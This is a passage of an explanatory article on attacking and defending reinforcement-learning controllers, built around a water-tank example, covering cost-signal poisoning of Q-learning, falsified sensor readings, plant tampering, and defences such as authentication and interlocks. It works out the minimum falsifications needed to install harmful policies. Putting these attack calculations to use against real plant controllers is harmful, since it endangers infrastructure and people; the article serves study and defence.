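# Making Reinforcement Learning Controllers Costly to Deceive and Limiting the Observations and Actions an Attacker Can Exploit

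## The learned controller, its attacker and the cost of deceiving it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, guided by a numerical score for the result of each try. Engineers use it to build controllers, which are programs that read sensors and send commands to pumps, valves, heaters or steering gear. Unlike a conventional controller, whose rule an engineer wrote, a learned controller follows a rule produced by training. When that rule is stored in the weights of a neural network, nobody can check it by reading it.

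Controllers, learned or not, act on sensor readings, so anyone who can falsify the readings can make the controller damage the machinery it runs. A learned controller also receives the score it learns from as a signal, which an attacker can falsify too. One broad family of defences makes successful deception harder, and the other reduces the set of readings and commands through which deception could do harm.

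### The control loop and the water tank

A controller and the machinery it controls, called the plant, form a loop. Sensors measure the plant, the controller picks a command, actuators such as pumps and valves carry it out and change the plant, and the sensors measure again. During training, the controller also receives a reward that scores its performance. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) identifies these three signals (observations, commands and rewards) as the places where an attacker can interfere with a learning system.

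The running example is a water tank that supplies a town. A pump fills the tank, a drain valve empties it, two level sensors measure the depth, and a learned controller operates the pump and valve. The town runs short if the water gets too low, and the tank overflows if the level gets too high.

The usual mathematical description of such a loop is the Markov decision process. It has a list of states s (low, middle and high for the tank) and a list of actions a (fill, hold and drain). Each state and action has a probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′, and a cost c(s, a) for that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less by giving a cost t steps away the weight γᵗ. Many papers use rewards instead of costs. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so the controller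 maximises rewards instead of minimising costs.

A policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. The best achievable total of discounted costs from a state is its value, V(s), and it satisfies

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The expression in the brackets has a name of its own, the Q-function:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

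Q(s, a) is the total cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. A controller with the right Q-function needs nothing else to find the best action in any state, since that action is the one with the lowest Q.

In the tank example, a step at the middle level costs nothing, a step at the low level costs 4 for the shortage, and a step at the high level costs 5 for the risk of flooding in a storm. Running the pump adds 1. Pumping into a tank that is already high adds another 15 for the overflow, so filling at the high level costs 21 in all. Filling always raises the level by one place and draining always lowers it by one, unless the level is already at that end of the scale. With γ set to 0.8, these values give the following Q-function.

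| Level | Fill | Hold | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Middle | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| High | 25 | 9 | 5 |

For example, the entry for filling at the high level is 21 + 0.8 × 5 = 25. The best policy is to fill when the level is low, hold when it is in the middle and drain when it is high, as an operator would expect.

A real controller seldom knows the probabilities, so it has to estimate Q from experience. In Q-learning, the algorithm that Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, analyse, the controller keeps a table of estimates and after each step moves one entry part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

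new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α [ c + γ min over b of Q(s′, b) − old Q(s, a) ],

with α a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose the estimate for filling at the high level stands, wrongly, at 5, level with draining. The controller tries filling, the tank spills, and the cost comes back as 21. The experienced total is 21 + 0.8 × 5 = 25, and with α = 0.5 the estimate climbs from 5 to 15. Now suppose someone alters the cost signal on its way back from 21 to 1. The experienced total becomes 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5, the estimate stays where it was, and the controller has learned nothing from an overflow.

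The controller usually does not know the true state, although we have assumed so far that it does. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, uses a more general model in which the controller must act on only an observation, which may be incomplete. There is a gap between state and observation even without an attacker, and an attacker who tampers with the sensors deliberately widens it.

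### What an attacker can touch

Wu and colleagues list five targets for an attack: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. The effect of attacking each one depends heavily on whether the controller is still learning. The table shows this for the first four, which lie outside the controller's own software.

| Target | In the tank | Attack during training | Attack in operation |
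|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Level readings | The controller learns a bad policy from wrong levels | A sound policy picks the wrong action |
| Actions | Commands to pump and valve | The controller learns the effects of commands that the machinery never carried out | The machinery does something other than what the policy chose |
| Rewards | The cost of each step | The controller learns to prefer the attacker's action | No effect, unless the controller is still learning |
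| Environment | The tank, pipes and pump | The controller learns to run a plant that differs from the real one | The policy meets a plant it never trained on |

Huang and colleagues add an easily overlooked phase, testing, between training and operation. False readings during testing can make a bad policy appear good.

The rows of the table can overlap, because one falsified sensor can open two channels. Huang and Zhu give the example of a drone whose reward depends on its distance from a destination, measured by satellite navigation, so a false position corrupts both the observation and the reward. The tank has the same weakness if its software computes the cost of each step from the level reading.

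An attacker can also control two channels at once. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an attacker who sits between the controller and the plant, sends harmful commands to the machinery, and feeds the controller invented readings of a plant running normally. For the tank, this means the pump runs at full speed while the display shows a steady middle level.

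All these attacks change something. An attacker can also simply listen, and what leaks out that way is knowledge of the system.

### What the attacker knows

Huang and Zhu classify attackers by the information they have. An omniscient attacker knows the transition probabilities, the true cost of every action in every state, and the full record of states and actions so far. A peer attacker has the same information as the controller, namely the states, actions and costs that have occurred. An ignorant attacker has only the past cost signals, and a blind attacker has no information. They point out that an attacker's knowledge is separate from its ability to interfere. Someone who knows everything about the tank may be able to shift the reading of only one sensor, and by a few centimetres at most.

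An attacker with full knowledge can compute the smallest falsification that achieves the goal, while one with no knowledge has to guess and will probably falsify more than necessary or fail.

Attackers can move up this classification over time. Rani and Franceschetti distinguish three kinds of man-in-the-middle attacker by what they need beforehand. A replay attacker records readings during normal operation and plays them back later, which takes no understanding of the system. A statistical-duplicate attacker knows the dynamics completely and can generate new readings with the same statistics as genuine ones. The third kind starts without a model and builds one by eavesdropping before it interferes. Rani and Franceschetti consider this kind the more practical threat because they regard perfect knowledge as unrealistic. Unlike the statistical-duplicate attacker, it needs time to learn the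 system, and a defender can try to lengthen that time.

### Damage minus attack cost

Huang and Zhu write the attacker's problem as a maximisation. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker chooses a falsification f so as to make

E [ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] − AttackCost(f)

as large as possible. The first term is the expected discounted total of the true costs that the plant suffers when the controller acts under deception. The second is what the attacker spends. (One can subtract from the first term the costs that the plant would have run up anyway. That changes the size of the result and leaves the best attack the same.)

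When the tank is at its high level, an attacker who makes the sensors read "low" causes the controller to fill it. If this happens once, the plant's total discounted cost is Q(high, fill) = 25 instead of 5, so the damage is 20. If the attacker keeps it up forever, each step costs 21, the total is 21 / (1 − 0.8) = 105, and the damage is 100. If each falsified reading costs the attacker 2, in the same currency and with the same discounting, the permanent attack costs 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 and leaves a net gain of 90. The net gain falls to zero when the price of a reading reaches 20.

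Huang and Zhu also consider an attacker who wants the controller to learn a particular policy, such as "fill when high", rather than to cause general damage. The first term then becomes 1 if the controller learns that policy and 0 if it does not. In other work the attacker has a fixed budget and does as much harm as it allows. This avoids the need to subtract attack cost from damage, which requires both to be in the same unit. An overflow has a repair bill, but it is much less clear how much money a thirty-centimetre falsification or a five per cent chance of getting caught is worth, so anyone who includes them in the formula has to choose a conversion rate.

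### The units of attack cost

The most common unit is size, the distance between the false signal and the true one, but size can itself be measured in several ways. Suppose one attacker takes 0.2 metres off each of ten successive level readings, and another takes 2 metres off a single reading. Both falsifications total 2 metres, but the second is ten times bigger by the largest single error and ten times smaller by the number of moments attacked. Huang and Zhu's general formula covers several of these choices because it adds up the distances between true and false signals over time. If the distance is defined as 1 whenever the two signals differ, the sum is the number of falsified moments.

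Control engineers often count devices instead. The security index of a pump or valve, for example, is the smallest number of sensors and actuators an attacker must take over to misuse it without leaving any trace in the readings. Another measure is the risk of detection, which a defender can raise with a watermark, a small secret random signal added to the commands whose effect must show up in genuine readings. A third is the data and time an attacker spends learning the system. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the time their detector needs to secure the system grows in proportion to the time the attacker has spent learning.

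A defence usually acts on one of these units and may leave the others unchanged. Suppose the tank's operator installs an alarm that sounds whenever the level reading jumps by more than 0.3 metres between two measurements. A single large falsification now carries a high risk of detection. But the alarm slows the attack without making it much harder, because an attacker can shift the reading by 0.05 metres at a time without triggering it and reach an error of one metre after twenty readings.

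Similarly, if the controller acts only when the tank's two level sensors agree, an attacker must falsify both readings, but compromising one device is still enough if both readings pass through the same network box. Training a policy to tolerate errors of half a metre means an attacker must falsify readings by a larger amount, but it doesn't increase the number of sensors they must compromise. Randomly changing the plant's settings forces an outsider to spend time learning them, but doesn't slow down an employee who can look them up.

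A claim that a method "increases the cost of attack" therefore means little unless we also know the unit in which cost is measured, what the attacker knows, and whether the attacker could switch to a method with a low cost in another unit.

### Exposure

A system's exposure is the set of observations and actions through which an attacker can affect the outcome. It excludes sensors that the policy does not use and commands that the machinery cannot carry out.

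Huang and Zhu represent a closed channel in the attacker's problem by setting AttackCost to infinity for any falsification outside the part of the system that the attacker can reach. In the formula, closing a channel is therefore the extreme case of raising AttackCost. In practice the two work quite differently, as the tank example shows.

Suppose the operator adds authentication to the sensor messages, so that each falsified reading costs the attacker 8 instead of 2. The permanent attack now costs 40 and the attacker's net gain falls from 90 to 60, but the damage to the plant is still 100. A finite cost deters the attack only if it exceeds what the attack is worth to the attacker, and the defender rarely knows that value. For example, a saboteur who values a flooded town at ten times the repair bill will accept a cost that would deter a blackmailer.

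Now suppose the operator leaves the messages alone and fits a mechanical float switch that cuts power to the pump whenever the tank is high. "Fill" at the high level then has the same effect as "hold". The same permanent deception keeps the tank high at a cost of 5 per step, or 25 in total, and the damage drops from 100 to 20. It stays at 20 however rich or well informed the attacker is. With both measures in place, the attacker would spend 40 to cause damage of 20, so an attacker who values the damage at its cost to the plant has no reason to try.

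The float switch prevents the controller from topping up a nearly full tank before a drought, even when the operator wants it to. Removing a sensor has a similar drawback, since it closes one way in but also removes a reading that could have exposed a false one elsewhere. Whether the switch closes the channel also depends on its wiring. An attacker on the network can't interfere with a switch that physically breaks the pump's circuit, but may be able to compromise one that sends its signal through the same network as the sensors. The attack is then possible with enough effort.

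### Where learned controllers run, and which signals people have falsified

Learned controllers are used outside the laboratory, though no one has documented large numbers of them. The best-known industrial case is an algorithm that the Japanese automation company Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary written and published by software without human review, reports a 35-day trial in early 2022 on two valves of a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, followed by official adoption there in 2023. It also reports that on 19 November 2026 the method was released as a standard function of CENTUM, Yokogawa's control system for industrial plants. Yokogawa (2025) confirms that a chemical plant has officially adopted the controller.

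A larger installation followed at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa announced their commissioning in October 2025. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, the engineers trained the controllers in a simulator, introduced them section by section, and left the plant's existing safety interlocks intact. The article reports savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and solvent, but these figures are preliminary and seem to come from the companies. The interlocks protect the plant as the float switch protects the tank, provided that an attacker cannot reach them by the same route as the controllers.

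Similar products are reaching water systems. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes software, launched at a 2026 trade conference, that adjusts chemical dosing, pumping and aeration while operators keep manual control. Because the software keeps learning as it runs, an attacker who can alter the data it learns from can attack it that way for as long as it is in service, so the entry "no effect" in the table of channels does not apply to it. *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behavior cloning* (2025), from the University of Almería and Imperial College London, reports a smaller project, a learned controller for acidity in an industrial photobioreactor (a vessel for growing microorganisms in light), and its authors believe this is the first industrial validation in a bioprocess.

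Observations are also falsified every day outside the laboratory, especially in satellite navigation. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) distinguishes jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal so that a receiver loses its position, from spoofing, which makes the receiver report a false one. Windward, a shipping-intelligence firm, counted more than 1,100 commercial ships in and around the Gulf whose navigation was disrupted by interference on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. Some of them appeared to be at airports or on dry land. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites an estimate of around 900 affected flights a day. Both figures include jamming as well as spoofing, so neither measures falsification alone.

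The cockpit reports matter for how attack cost is measured. Spoofed signals spread from the receiver into aircraft clocks, weather radar and the ground-proximity warning system, which then tells pilots flying at a safe height to pull up. The attacker needs only a radio transmitter and breaks into no device on board, so a defence that measures attack cost by counting compromised devices would put it at zero. A source of position that the transmitter does not affect helps. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that when probable jamming hit about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands in November 2026, the seven bound for Schiphol that reported trouble landed safely using alternative systems. That was a loss of signal, however, which a crew notices more easily than a plausible false position.

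These incidents are documented, but they affected ordinary navigation equipment with human crews in charge, and the commercial ships and aircraft were mostly bystanders to military interference. As examples of industrial sabotage, Rani and Franceschetti name the attacks on the Ukrainian power grid, a German steel mill and an Australian sewage system, along with Stuxnet, the malware that struck Iran's uranium enrichment plant, but they do not say that a learned controller was involved in any of them.

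In the work described here, the evidence that such deception works on learned controllers comes from calculation and simulation. Huang and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that collides after satellite spoofing is hypothetical. Huang and Zhu compute a case similar to the tank, a hydroelectric reservoir with three levels and one valve, in which false cost signals teach the controller to keep the valve shut when the water is at its highest. They assume the transition probabilities, and the reservoir has no interlock.

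## Falsified rewards in training and the amount of falsification needed

The reservoir calculation shows that false costs can lead a controller to learn a harmful policy, but not how far they must be from the true costs. Huang and Zhu work this out for Q-learning. They assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and that the attacker reports the same false cost whenever the same action occurs in the same state. They call such an attack "stealthy", although consistent false costs can still be easy to notice.

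### Where the learner ends up

Write c for the true costs and c̃ for the reported ones. The Q-learning update uses only the cost it receives, so false reports lead it to the solution of the usual equation with c̃ in place of c:

Q̃(s, a) = c̃(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) min over b of Q̃(s′, b).

Huang and Zhu prove that the controller's table of Q-values converges to this solution with probability one if the false costs are bounded and the step size α shrinks at a suitable rate. The equation has only one solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two candidate tables reduces the largest difference between their entries to at most γ times its previous value. More training therefore only brings the table closer to the wrong answer. If the falsification stops, the table moves back towards the true values, but slowly, because the steps have become small.

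To see how far apart the true and false tables can be, let δ be the largest change the attacker makes to any single cost, which is how Huang and Zhu measure the size of a falsification, and let Δ now be the largest difference between Q̃ and Q. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

Q̃(s, a) − Q(s, a) = c̃(s, a) − c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ min Q̃(s′, ·) − min Q(s′, ·) ].

The difference in costs is at most δ. The sum is at most Δ, because moving each entry by at most Δ cannot move the minimum by more than that, and averaging cannot enlarge it. So Δ ≤ δ + γΔ, which rearranges to

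Δ ≤ δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.8, a falsification of size 1 moves the Q-values by at most 5, and with γ = 0.99 by at most 100. An attacker reaches this limit by raising every cost by δ, because the increase then applies at every future step. But this attack is useless because it raises all the Q-values equally, which leaves the best action in every state unchanged.

### The robust region

To change the policy, the attacker has to change which action has the lowest Q-value. Let D be the smallest distance, again measured by the largest entry, between the true Q-table and a table in which the attacker's policy is best. Since the table moves by at most δ / (1 − γ), the attacker cannot succeed as long as

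δ < (1 − γ) D.

Huang and Zhu use the term "robust region" for the set of reported costs within this distance of the true costs. Its size depends on the plant and on the policy the attacker wants. No minimum size holds for every plant, because D is close to zero wherever two actions are almost equally good.

A two-level version of the water tank illustrates this. Water flows in steadily, and the controller decides only whether to open or close the drain valve. Whatever the current level, opening the valve brings the tank to the normal level N by the next step, and closing it brings the tank to the high level H. With γ = 0.5, the costs and Q-values are as follows.

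| Level and action | Cost of the step | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| N, open | 1 | 5/3 |
| N, closed | 0 | 4/3 |
| H, open | 2 | 8/3 |
| H, closed | 5 | 19/3 |

The best policy closes the valve at N and opens it at H, so the tank alternately fills and drains. Suppose the attacker wants the valve always closed. The tank would then stay high at a true cost of 5 per step, and the total cost starting from H would rise from 8/3 to 10.

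At N the controller already chooses "closed". At H, "closed" is worse than "open" by 11/3, and the smallest change that removes this gap lowers one entry and raises the other by 11/6 each. So D is 11/6, and the robust region has a radius of 0.5 × 11/6 = 11/12, or about 0.92. No smaller falsification can teach the controller to keep the valve closed.

### The exact condition

The robust region tells a defender what is certainly safe, and an attack that leaves it may still fail. Huang and Zhu also give a condition that is exact. Let W(s) be the total reported cost of following the attacker's policy forever from state s. Q-learning settles on that policy if and only if, for every state s and every action a that the policy does not choose there,

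c̃(s, a) > W(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) W(s′).

In words, a single departure from the attacker's policy must always look like a mistake. In the tank, W(H) = 2 c̃(H, closed) and W(N) = c̃(N, closed) + c̃(H, closed), so the condition becomes two inequalities:

c̃(H, open) > 1.5 c̃(H, closed) − 0.5 c̃(N, closed)

c̃(N, open) > 0.5 c̃(N, closed) + 0.5 c̃(H, closed).

The true costs satisfy neither inequality, since 2 is less than 7.5 in the H inequality and 1 is less than 2.5 in the N inequality. An attacker who can change each cost by up to δ can most easily satisfy the H inequality by lowering the cost of "H, closed" and raising the others. The inequality then becomes 2 + δ > 1.5 (5 − δ) − 0.5 δ, or δ > 11/6. The N inequality also holds with changes of that size, so the true threshold is 11/6, twice the guaranteed radius.

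The attacker must find the smallest falsification that meets the condition. If attack size is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, this is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly. For the tank, the solution is to report costs of 1.5 (open) and 0.5 (closed) at N, and 3.5 (open) and 2.5 (closed) at H. These changes have a size of exactly 3, and the attacker must add a tiny amount to break the ties. If attack size is instead the number of falsified entries, the problem becomes combinatorial and can be hard for a large plant. In the tank, falsifying one entry is enough if the attacker reports less than 4/3 for "H, closed" instead of 5.

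All these calculations require the transition probabilities. An attacker who doesn't know them but sees each action can report 0 for "closed" and 1 for "open" at both levels. The condition then holds whatever the transition probabilities are, although one of the reports differs from the true value by 5. Keeping the plant model secret makes the attacker falsify more but doesn't prevent the attack.

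### What to authenticate

If the operator authenticates some of the cost signals, the attacker cannot alter them. Solving the two inequalities again with those costs fixed at their true values gives the new thresholds.

| Authenticated costs | Threshold for the largest change | Fewest entries to falsify |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11/6 ≈ 1.83 | 1 |
| Both at N | 3 | 1 |
| Only "H, closed" | 11/3 ≈ 3.67 | 2 |
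| Both at H | 11 | 2 |

If the costs at N are authenticated, the attacker has to make the costs at H look low enough that the controller lets the tank fill. This requires reporting less than 2 for "H, closed", a change of 3. If the costs at H are authenticated instead, the attacker can only make the costs at N look so high that the controller does not drain the tank. This requires reporting more than 11 for "N, closed", whose true cost is 0, and more than 8 for "N, open".

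Both choices authenticate two signals, but the threshold is 3 for one and 11 for the other. Authenticating "H, closed" alone is more effective than authenticating both costs at N, which doesn't help at all if attacks are measured by the number of falsified entries. It is therefore better to authenticate the cost of the harmful action first.

If the software computes the cost from a level reading, the authentication has to cover the reading too. Otherwise, a false reading will produce a false cost with a valid signature.

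In larger plants, partial protection can still let the attacker succeed, whatever the true costs are. Huang and Zhu give a sufficient condition for this that depends only on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the attacker's policy. Linear programming software can check the condition, so a defender can run the same check before deciding what to protect. Protection is complete when no action taken in an authenticated state can lead to a state whose costs the attacker can falsify, because the Q-values in the authenticated states then depend only on true costs.

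### The reservoir

The hydroelectric reservoir example shows both the guarantee and the limits of partial protection. At the highest level, keeping the turbine valve shut has a cost of 30 and opening it has a reward of 5. At the middle level, keeping it shut has a cost of 6 and opening it has a reward of 10. At the lowest level, neither action has a cost or reward. With γ = 0.8 and unfalsified costs, the controller learns to open the valve at the two upper levels and shut it at the lowest.

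The attacker wants the valve shut at the highest level too. The Q-values there are 8.71 for "shut" and −26.61 for "open", a gap of 35.32, so D is 17.66 and the radius is 0.2 × 17.66 = 3.53. Huang and Zhu conclude that an attacker who can change one cost by at most 3.5 cannot succeed. This is correct but very cautious, because under the exact condition even an attacker who can change every cost needs changes of 17.66, five times the radius. An attacker who can falsify only the cost of shutting the valve at the highest level has to lower that cost from 30 to below about −5.3, so the false signal would have to present an overflow risk as a profit.

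Huang and Zhu also find that false costs at one level can change the policy at another. By altering the cost at the middle level, the attacker can make the controller open the valve at the lowest level, where it should be storing water. (For this part they lower the true cost of 30 to 9, without comment.)

They then consider an attacker who wants the valve shut at the highest level and open at the lowest, when the costs at the lowest level are authentic. Whatever those costs are, the attacker can succeed by making the costs at the other two levels look so high that refilling the reservoir never seems worthwhile. Falsifying the costs at the highest level alone is also enough.

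### Stored records and linear controllers

Many controllers learn from a stored record of past operation instead of live signals. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and co-workers on a learner that estimates average rewards and transition frequencies from such a record, then computes the best policy. The attacker changes the stored rewards as little as possible while ensuring that the target action beats every other action in every state by a set margin. This too is a convex problem, and Ma and co-workers prove that it has a solution and bound the amount of change required. Because the learner averages rewards, an attacker who wants to shift its estimate for an action by one unit must shift every record of that action by one unit, or a single record by much more. The records of a well-run plant contain few overflows, so the entries that matter most for safety may require the least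 falsification.

The optimisation becomes too large for long records. Zhang and co-workers avoid this by falsifying rewards as they arrive and adapting to the learner's progress. In a simple grid world, they steered the learner to a target they chose.

Continuous quantities such as positions and speeds do not fit in a table. In *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, Huang and Zhu (2022) extend the analysis to a standard model for such quantities. The next state is a linear function of the present state x and the command u, plus noise, and the cost is a quadratic function of x and u. The best policy is then u = Kx + k, where K is a matrix of gains and k is a fixed offset. The attacker falsifies the coefficients of the cost function.

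As in the table, a small falsification can change the policy by at most an amount proportional to the falsification's size. But the constants in this bound are hard to use. One of them has 1 − ‖E⁻¹‖ in its denominator, where E is the matrix of costs on the commands. This expression equals −1 in the paper's own example, so the stated guarantee does not apply there.

An attacker who can falsify every entry of a cost table can make the learner adopt any policy. The attacker is more limited in the linear case, because some linear policies are not optimal for any cost function of the permitted quadratic form. A learner that fits only such functions can never learn those policies, however false its data. Huang and Zhu say these include every policy that makes the system unstable. That is slightly too strong when costs are discounted, since a policy under which errors grow by less than about 5 per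 cent a step can still be optimal at the paper's discount factor of 0.9. Some stable policies also cannot be learned, and the paper gives a test for identifying them.

The attacker can still install harmful policies. If the gains K pass the test, the attacker can install any offset k with them, and the offset determines where the system comes to rest. In the paper's simulation, a vehicle should settle at the origin of a three-dimensional space, but the attacker wants it to settle at (1, 0, −1). A learner trained on 400 falsified records learned almost exactly the policy the attacker wanted. Measured by root-sum-square, the falsification was 2.296 per cent of the size of the true costs. A second learner, which updated its policy while running, learned nearly the same offset. The first learner's gains barely changed, so an engineer who checked only whether the controller was stable would have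 found nothing wrong.

### Changing the plant instead of the costs

An attacker can also report the true costs but tamper with the plant during training, for instance by partly blocking the drain, so that the controller learns the wrong consequences of its actions. Huang and colleagues describe how Rakhsha and co-workers find the attack of this kind with the lowest cost. For each state and action, they add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the next state, then combine these sums into a single attack cost. The attacker minimises this cost while making the target policy beat, by a set margin, every policy that differs from it in one state. Each transition must also keep at least a set fraction of its original probability, which limits how much the attacker can change the plant.

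Rakhsha and co-workers show that changing a small number of transitions can be enough. Their attack assumes knowledge of the whole decision process, and the calculation scales poorly. Later attacks require less knowledge of the process, and one by Sun and co-workers requires none.

In the two-level tank, however, no attack of this kind can teach the controller to keep the valve always closed. Leaving the valve open costs at most 2 per step, or 4 in total, wherever the water goes, while closing it at the high level costs 5 immediately. Closing can never look better at that level unless the costs are falsified, so in this tank the cost signals should be protected before the dynamics.

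### Learning from reports that may be false

Defences against reward poisoning were rare when Huang and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021. They name one, by Banihashem and co-workers, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across all true rewards that could plausibly underlie the reported ones. The defence therefore depends on which true rewards are considered plausible.

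Suppose the tank's controller receives the reports from the convex problem: 1.5 and 0.5 at N, 3.5 and 2.5 at H. If the defender assumes only that each report may be wrong by up to some amount b, the defence achieves nothing. The worst case for every policy is that all true costs are b higher than reported. This adds the same amount to every policy's total cost, so the attacker's policy still ranks best.

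The defender does better by also assuming that the attacker spent as little as possible. An economical attacker stops as soon as the target policy wins, which leaves the two actions almost tied at each level. Working backwards from those ties, the true costs must have been

N, open: 1.5 − m

N, closed: 0.5 + 0.5m − 0.5h

H, open: 3.5 − h

H, closed: 2.5 + 0.5m + 1.5h

for some unknown m and h that are zero or more. (The actual values are m = 0.5 and h = 1.5.) If h is large, keeping the valve closed at H is ruinous. Among policies that always choose the same action at the same level, only "always open" has a limited worst case from both levels, at most 3 from N and 5 from H. Under the true costs it totals 2 from N and 3 from H. The best policy would total 4/3 and 8/3, and the attacker's policy 5 and 10. The defence therefore avoids most of the damage but drains a tank that could safely have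 filled.

It also relies heavily on the assumption that the attacker falsifies no more than necessary. An attacker who knows the defence can falsify the reports slightly more, moving them past the tie, and the true costs are then no longer among those the defender considers. If two actions are nearly tied without any falsification, the defence makes the controller needlessly cautious.

### Penalties, limits on reports and the discount factor

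A designer who sets the costs can widen the gap between a safe action and a dangerous one. If closing the valve at H costs 20 instead of 5, the threshold for "always closed" rises from 1.83 to 28/3, or about 9.3. This helps against an attacker who can shift a signal only by a fixed amount. It doesn't help against an attacker who can replace the signal with any number, because that attacker still needs to falsify only one entry. Multiplying all the costs by ten also raises the threshold tenfold, but this gives no protection if the attacker's falsifications grow in proportion.

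Small gaps between actions are not always worth widening. An attacker who wants the tank drained even at the normal level needs reward changes of only 1/6, because the two actions are nearly equal in value there. For the same reason, the plant loses only 1/3 from each wrong choice.

Software can also reject impossible reports, which works well in the tank example when combined with authentication. Suppose the software accepts only costs between 0 and 5, the range of the true costs. This check alone does not stop the attack from the convex problem, whose reports all lie between 0.5 and 3.5. But if the operator also authenticates the single signal "H, closed", keeping the valve closed at H has a reported total cost of 5 / (1 − 0.5) = 10, the highest total that acceptable reports can produce. Falsification then cannot make opening the valve look worse than keeping it closed, so the two defenses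 together stop the attack completely, provided that the harmful action has the highest cost the software accepts.

Some systems have no fixed range to check against, or no cost function written by an engineer. Huang and Zhu's 2022 paper mentions recommendation systems that learn from clicks and purchases, and robots that learn from the dissatisfaction of the people who work with them. In such systems the designer cannot recompute the cost from trusted measurements and has to protect the feedback itself.

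Lowering the discount factor γ can enlarge the guaranteed robust region, whose radius contains the factor 1 − γ, without making the controller harder to attack. In the tank, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the guaranteed radius from 0.20 to 0.92, but the true threshold falls from 1.97 to 1.83, which makes the attacker's task slightly easier. The change also makes the controller more short-sighted.

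Temporal-difference learning, which estimates the total cost of a given policy, has a parameter λ that controls how far back each new experience corrects earlier estimates. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, show that false costs add an error of at most a constant times the size of the falsification, and that this limit does not depend on λ.

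## Policies that resist falsified observations

An attacker can still deceive a controller that has learned from true costs by falsifying the readings it acts on during operation. Training can make the policy less sensitive to false readings, so the attacker must falsify more to cause the same damage. Training methods differ in how much more falsification they force and how much they reduce normal performance.

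### The true state and the reported state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the model that most of this work uses, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the attacker may report any state in a set B(s), usually all those within a distance ε of s. This ε is the attack budget for a single reading. The policy chooses its action based on the reported state, but the plant's next state depends on that action and the true state s.

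This attacker picks the worst error at every step, unlike ordinary sensor noise, which follows fixed probabilities. "Robust" can also refer to a different problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out that a robust Markov decision process guards against the worst transition probabilities. In that case, the controller reads the true level, but the pump may be weaker than it was in training. A policy that is robust in that sense may still fail when a reading is false. Neither model covers an attacker who misleads the controller by behaving strangely in front of its sensors, without falsifying any readings.

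### The best attack on a fixed policy

Once the policy no longer changes, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process, which Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, write out. Its states are the true states of the plant, its actions are the possible reports, and its reward is the controller's loss. Reinforcement learning can therefore find a nearly optimal attack. With π(r) for the action that the policy takes on report r, the worst total cost from state s satisfies

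W(s) = max over r in B(s) of [ c(s, π(r)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(r)) W(s′) ].

Zhang and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation converges to the right answer, so a defender who knows the plant can use it to measure how badly a policy may fail.

In the three-level tank example, the best policy fills at the low level, holds at the middle and drains at the high level. The attacker can shift each reading by at most one level. When the tank is high, the attacker reports "middle" and the controller holds, so the tank stays high at a cost of 5 per step, for a discounted total of 25. When the tank is at the middle level, the attacker reports "low" and the controller fills, which costs 1 and leads to the high level, for a total of 1 + 0.8 × 25 = 21. When the tank is low, the attacker does best by reporting the truth. The controller then fills, for a total of 5 + 0.8 × 21 = 21.8, whereas reporting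 "middle" forever would keep the tank low and give a total of only 20. Without an attack, the totals from the low, middle and high levels are 5, 0 and 5.

An attacker who considered only the immediate mistake would miss the value of that truthful report, so tests against short-sighted attacks can make a policy look safer than it is. With a budget large enough to shift readings by two levels, the attacker can report "low" when the level is high. This causes the permanent overflow from the first tank example and raises the total from 25 to 105.

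A controller that ignores its readings is immune to false ones. Always holding gives a total of 0 from the middle level and 25 from the high level. Always draining gives 16 from the middle level and 17.8 from the high level. No policy that uses only the current reading can match the better figure at both levels, because the attacker can produce any of the three readings at the middle level, and only "always hold" is then sure to avoid a loss there. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that under the strongest attack, a policy that is best from every state may not exist, so the designer has to decide which states matter most. They also show that a policy that chooses partly at random can beat every deterministic one.

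### Penalising changes of action

Early defences added falsified readings to the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that this often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. They cite an early defence that raised the score under attack in the video game Pong only from −21 to −5, on a scale that runs from −21 to 21.

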